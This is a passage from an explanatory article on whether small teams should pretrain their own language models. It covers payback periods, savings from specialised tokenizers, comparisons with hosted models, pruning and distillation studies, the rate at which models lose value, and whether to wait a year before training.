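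F is the easiest to estimate, because the formula 6ND and a GPU price list give most of it. To estimate T, the team has to guess its future traffic and how long the model will stay worth using. To estimate s, it has to predict the quality of a model that doesn't exist yet and find the smallest free model that matches it. R is mostly guesswork before launch, since customers who say they prefer a home-grown model may not pay more for one.

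### A $1.3 million run

At the reference rates, pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens costs about $1.3 million in GPU time. If the model saves 5 cents per million tokens, it has to process 26 trillion tokens to recover that cost, which takes 71 years at a billion tokens a day. Including the trials and staff from the earlier budget raises the cost to $3.4 million and the payback time to nearly 190 years.

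The table shows how long it takes to recover $1.3 million at other savings and volumes.

| Saving per million tokens | 100 million tokens a day | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 3,560 years | 356 years | 36 years | 3.6 years |
| 5 cents | 712 years | 71 years | 7 years | 9 months |
| 50 cents | 71 years | 7 years | 9 months | 26 days |

Few small teams have the traffic shown in the right-hand columns. Arcee's Trinity Large preview handled about 56 billion tokens a day in its first two months on OpenRouter, and at that volume a saving of 5 cents per million tokens would repay the run in 15 months. The software company with the support questions handles perhaps 300,000 tokens a day, so it would save 1.5 cents a day at the same rate.

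Saving even 5 cents per million tokens is hard. A 7-billion-parameter model that generates text for many users at once, at 10% of an H100's peak speed, costs about 12 cents per million tokens. A model of the same size costs the same to run whoever trained it, so to save 5 cents the team would need a model with about 4 billion parameters that is as good as the free one with 7 billion. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, that is impossible with equally good data and methods, however much text the team trains on, because the size penalty for 4 billion parameters exceeds the free model's size and data penalties combined.

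A specialised tokenizer is a more realistic source of savings. Agaram needs 13 billion fewer FLOP per Tamil word than Gemma 4 E4B, which saves about 11 cents per million words if both generate text at 10% of peak speed. A translation service that handled 100 million Tamil words a day would recover Agaram's $4,765 pretraining cost in 15 months, or the $13,900 that the team spent on both of its models in three and a half years. This comparison holds for translation because Agaram translates better than Gemma, but it wouldn't hold for a chatbot that has to know facts.

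### Comparing with a hosted model

Pretraining is much easier to justify when the alternative is an expensive hosted model. Kimi K3's hosted prices are $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A service that reads four tokens for every one it writes would pay an average of $5.40 per million tokens, or nearly $2 million a year at a billion tokens a day. Two H100s running a 7-billion-parameter model could handle the same traffic for $144 a day. If that model were good enough for the service, the savings would repay a $1.3 million pretraining run in about eight months.

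But a downloaded 7-billion-parameter model would save just as much from the first week. The saving comes from running a small model on rented machines, so a business plan shouldn't credit it to pretraining.

When traffic is light, even self-hosting costs more than paying per token. The software company's 300,000 tokens a day would cost about $49 a month at K3's prices, compared with $2,200 for an H100 that runs continuously. The H100 becomes cheaper above about 13 million tokens a day. If the alternative is a model that costs 90 cents per million tokens, roughly the output price of the reasoning version of Trinity Large, that threshold rises to 80 million.

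### Cutting a small model out of a large one

A team that wants a smaller model than it can download doesn't have to start from random weights. It can remove the least useful parts of a larger checkpoint, which is called pruning, and then repair the damage by distillation. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, set out a version of this at Nvidia called Minitron, which many later projects follow:

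1. Run about a thousand sample passages through the large model and record how strongly each attention head, each neuron and each position in the token representations responds. This needs only forward passes, so it is cheap.
2. Delete the parts that respond most weakly, which removes rows and columns from the matrices. To choose whole layers to delete, take out one at a time and measure how much worse the predictions get.
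3. Try several shapes, some with fewer layers and some with narrower ones. Train each briefly, on about 1.8 billion tokens, and keep the best. The brief training matters because narrower models only overtook shallower ones after some of it.
4. Run the original model and the pruned one on the same text, and train the pruned one to match the original's probabilities.

The loss in the last step is

$$L_{\text{distil}} = \sum_{v} p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

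where $p_v$ is the original model's probability for token $v$ and $q_v$ is the pruned model's. The sum covers the whole vocabulary and is zero when the two models agree. After "She ordered a", ordinary pretraining uses only the word that the writer chose. Distillation also uses the probability that the large model gave to every other word, so each position in the text provides more information. Both models need the same tokenizer for this, which means that pruning won't fix a tokenizer that suits the team's language badly.

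The inherited weights give the pruned model a large head start. Muralidharan and colleagues cut a 15-billion-parameter model down to 8 billion, and after 1.8 billion tokens of training its loss was 2.05. A model of the same size trained from random weights had a loss of 3.95 after the same number of tokens. The finished pruned model, trained on 94 billion tokens, scored 63.8% on MMLU. Nvidia's earlier model of that size, pretrained on 3.8 trillion tokens, scored 54.7%.

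That is 40 times fewer tokens, but the saving in compute is smaller because the large model also has to process all the text. At the reference rates, the distillation run costs about $16,000 and the older pretraining run about $408,000, or 25 times as much. A team that downloads the large model gets this full saving, but Nvidia had to pretrain that model too, so the method cut its compute for a family of three models by a factor of only 1.8.

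In an earlier project, *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) pruned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 2.7 billion parameters, then used ordinary next-token training on 50 billion tokens. The resulting model averaged 56.7 on 11 tests, compared with 55.7 for OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, which had trained on a trillion tokens from random weights. The researchers estimated that their method used 3% of the compute needed to train from scratch. At the reference rates, the pruning and training together cost under $2,000.

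### Newer versions, and a small team's attempt

Nvidia has since developed a way to produce several sizes in one run. The models are nested, so each smaller one consists of the most important parts of the next larger one, and a small added network learns which parts to keep at each size. Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron Elastic*, used 110 billion training tokens to make models with 9 and 6 billion parameters from a 12-billion-parameter model. Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Star Elastic*, extended the method to a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using 160 billion tokens to make versions with 23 and 12 billion parameters.

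Both papers report a 360-fold reduction compared with pretraining and a 7-fold reduction compared with earlier compression methods. The larger figure depends on a generous baseline of 20 trillion training tokens per model, which is how many the 12-billion-parameter model was trained on, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025). Training two new models for that long would take 40 trillion tokens, about 360 times 110 billion. Few small teams would train a 6-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, so most would save much less. The run itself would cost a small team roughly $20,000 at the reference rates, before the extra cost of its long contexts.

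Companies that release small models also use these methods. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral cut a 24-billion-parameter model to 14 billion, then 8 billion, then 3 billion, with distillation after each cut. Mistral trained the new models on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored within a tenth of a point of Qwen3 8B on a corrected version of MMLU. Mistral released them under Apache 2.0. A small team should therefore check whether someone has already made a model of the size it wants.

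With help from Nvidia, the Polish Bielik project used a much smaller budget to reduce its own 11-billion-parameter model to 7.35 billion. The team removed 10 of the model's 50 layers and narrowed the rest (Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues, 2026, *Bielik-Minitron-7B*). Distilling each candidate model took two to three days on 16 H200s, and all the experiments took about three weeks. At $3 per GPU-hour, running the GPUs continuously for that long would cost about $24,000. The small model kept about 90% of the large one's performance overall and 81% of its translation score.

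If both models generate text at 10% of peak speed, the smaller one saves about 6 cents per million tokens. At a billion tokens a day, those savings would recover the $24,000 in 13 months, but would take 71 years to recover the cost of the pretraining run. The smaller model also leaves working memory free on a 24-gigabyte gaming card, which the larger one nearly fills. However, the team has to accept the lower quality and repeat the finetuning.

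### When pruning disappoints

Average scores can hide large losses in particular skills. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes how Nvidia cut Llama 3.1 8B to about 4 billion parameters in two versions, one made by removing half the layers and the other by narrowing them. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested the version with fewer layers and found that it kept 49% of the original's score on school mathematics and 34% on a coding test, even after distillation on 94 billion tokens. This result covers only one model, and the version with narrower layers may have kept more.

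The cost can also exceed the formula's estimate. Before the distillation, Nvidia trained the original Llama further on its own text because Meta hadn't released the pretraining data. *UniComp* (2026) estimates that the two steps took 120 to 140 hours on about 256 H100s, which would cost $92,000 to $108,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. The formula gives $19,000 at 40% utilisation. *UniComp* assumed the processing speeds, so the true figure may be lower.

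In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether pruning is worth doing. They pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to 4.5 billion parameters by narrowing its layers, and trained it on another 50 billion tokens. It averaged 66.3% on eight tests, while a model of the same shape trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens scored 59.9%. When they trained the model from scratch on all 250 billion tokens, it scored 67.5% and used less compute in total than the pruned one, because a smaller model needs less compute for each token.

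Anyone who has to pay for the large model might as well train the small one directly. When the large model is free, the two options cost $2,800 and $14,200 at the reference rates, for roughly equal results. The advantage of pruning almost disappeared when Xu and colleagues removed about 80% of the parameters, so a team should start from a checkpoint no more than two or three times the size it wants.

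### How quickly a model loses value

A pretrained model loses value because other people learn to make an equally good one for less. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and modelled a language model's ability C as

$$C = k\ln F_{\text{train}} + b$$

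where $F_{\text{train}}$ is its training compute. The slope k shows how much extra compute helps when the method stays the same, and b measures the quality of the method. They estimated k as 0.168 from three generations of Llama models, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year. The uncertainty is very large, from no improvement to a factor of 50, mostly because k differs between the Llama generations.

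Ho and colleagues left out distilled models. A more direct measure includes them and tracks how the least training compute used to reach a given benchmark score fell between 2023 and 2025. By this measure, the compute needed to catch up with an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

Inefficient models such as Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 explain only part of the higher figure. Their developers used so much compute that later models could match them with far less, even without especially clever methods. Leaving out both models lowers the higher figure from 57 to 44 and doesn't change the lower one. Other problems are harder to correct for. Developers may have trained newer models with these benchmarks in mind, and models that reason at length need less training compute for a given score partly because they use more compute for each answer.

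*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that much of the improvement comes from better data, including distillation, but gives no overall figure for its effect on training compute. It estimates that better learning algorithms have probably contributed less than a factor of ten since 2018, apart from the basic transformer design and the Chinchilla correction. In its example at a small team's scale, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and a recent version of nanochat, trained for $73, matches it on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. The cost fell by a factor of 600 in seven years, or 2.5 a year. The article roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to faster software and 8 to better text.

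These rates imply very different costs for repeating a $1.3 million run:

| Yearly improvement | Cost after one year (dollars) | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times, including hardware | 520,000 | 208,000 |
| 6 times | 217,000 | 36,000 |
| 16 times | 81,000 | 5,100 |
| 60 times | 22,000 | 360 |

The last row's figure of $360 for repeating that run in 2028 is unrealistic because it extrapolates a short trend. But even the slowest rate halves the cost within a year.

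The saving on running costs can disappear sooner. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts an estimate that the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality falls about threefold a year. Suppose the best free model costs 12 cents per million tokens and the team's own costs 7. After t years, the saving in cents is

$$s(t) = 12 \times 3^{-t} - 7$$

The saving reaches zero after six months, when someone has released a free model that is as good and as cheap to run. By then the team has saved less than it would have in three months at the original 5 cents. To recover $1.3 million within the six months, it would have to serve about 320 billion tokens a day, nearly six times as many as the Trinity preview handled. A model for a rare language or an unusual kind of data might keep its advantage longer, because fewer developers are working on a replacement.

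### Training now or waiting a year

If methods improve by a factor of g in a year and GPU rents change by a factor of r, a run that costs F now will cost

$$F_{\text{next year}} = F \times \frac{r}{g}$$

Rents have been rising in 2026, which weakens the case for waiting. Suppose they rise by half over the next year. A sixfold improvement in methods would still cut the cost of the $1.3 million run to $325,000. If methods improve about 1.9 times a year, as GPT-2's history suggests when cheaper hardware is excluded, the cost falls to about $1 million. If the team benefits only from better learning algorithms, which improve by 30% a year according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the cost rises to $1.5 million.

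Waiting will probably make a large run cheaper, because GPU rents would have to rise sixfold in a year to cancel a sixfold improvement in methods. Rents could also fall. EconoTimes reports that in the last week of November, the rental price of Nvidia's B200 rose 4.7% while the B300's fell 5.7%.

Training now makes sense only if the model would earn more during the delay than waiting would save. In the sixfold case, waiting a year saves $975,000. A small project saves less, because only $26,000 of the earlier $126,000 budget for a compute-optimal model is GPU time, and waiting won't lower the cost of engineers.

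While it waits, the team can finetune a current checkpoint and start serving customers. Its examples and test questions will still be useful if it pretrains later, and it can use its traffic records to measure T instead of guessing. It may also find that the next free checkpoint is good enough.

### Skills, independence and research

Some teams pretrain for reasons that don't appear in a sales forecast. They can still put a rough price on them.

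A team can sensibly value the skills it gains from pretraining at the cost of the cheapest other way to get them. Someone can learn a great deal about pretraining from a nanochat run that costs about $100. A team would learn more from a $1.3 million run, such as how to keep hundreds of GPUs busy for weeks, but it could instead hire someone who has done that before. At the salary assumed earlier, three months of an experienced engineer's time costs $50,000. The chance that the people it trains will leave also lowers the value of those skills to the team.

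Independence from other companies' weights is a form of insurance, worth the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. If there is a 10% chance each year that suitable checkpoints stop appearing, and this would cost the team $500,000, protection is worth up to $50,000 a year. A single pretraining run doesn't protect the team for long, because its own model goes out of date as fast as a downloaded one. At a 10% annual risk, a new $1.3 million run every year is justified only if the potential loss is at least $13 million. Those runs could be reasonable for Arcee, because its whole business depended on other companies' weights. Most firms can get much of the protection by keeping copies of two or three good checkpoints.

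A research finding is worth at least what it saves on later runs. The optimizer in the Puro-2B recipe needed 16% less compute than its predecessor, so a finding like that is worth up to $16,000 to a laboratory that plans to spend another $100,000 on training. Published findings also save money for other people, which a university or public funder may count as a return even though a company wouldn't. Before paying for a full run, the laboratory should ask whether a few runs at a hundredth of the size would answer the same question.

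When these estimates are too uncertain to add up, a team can take the cost that savings won't cover and ask whether it would pay that much for the other benefits without getting a model. A compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model will probably save nothing on serving, so the skills, independence and findings would have to be worth the whole $126,000. Many companies wouldn't pay that much for them, though a curious engineer could easily decide they were worth the $250 cost of a 1-billion-parameter run.
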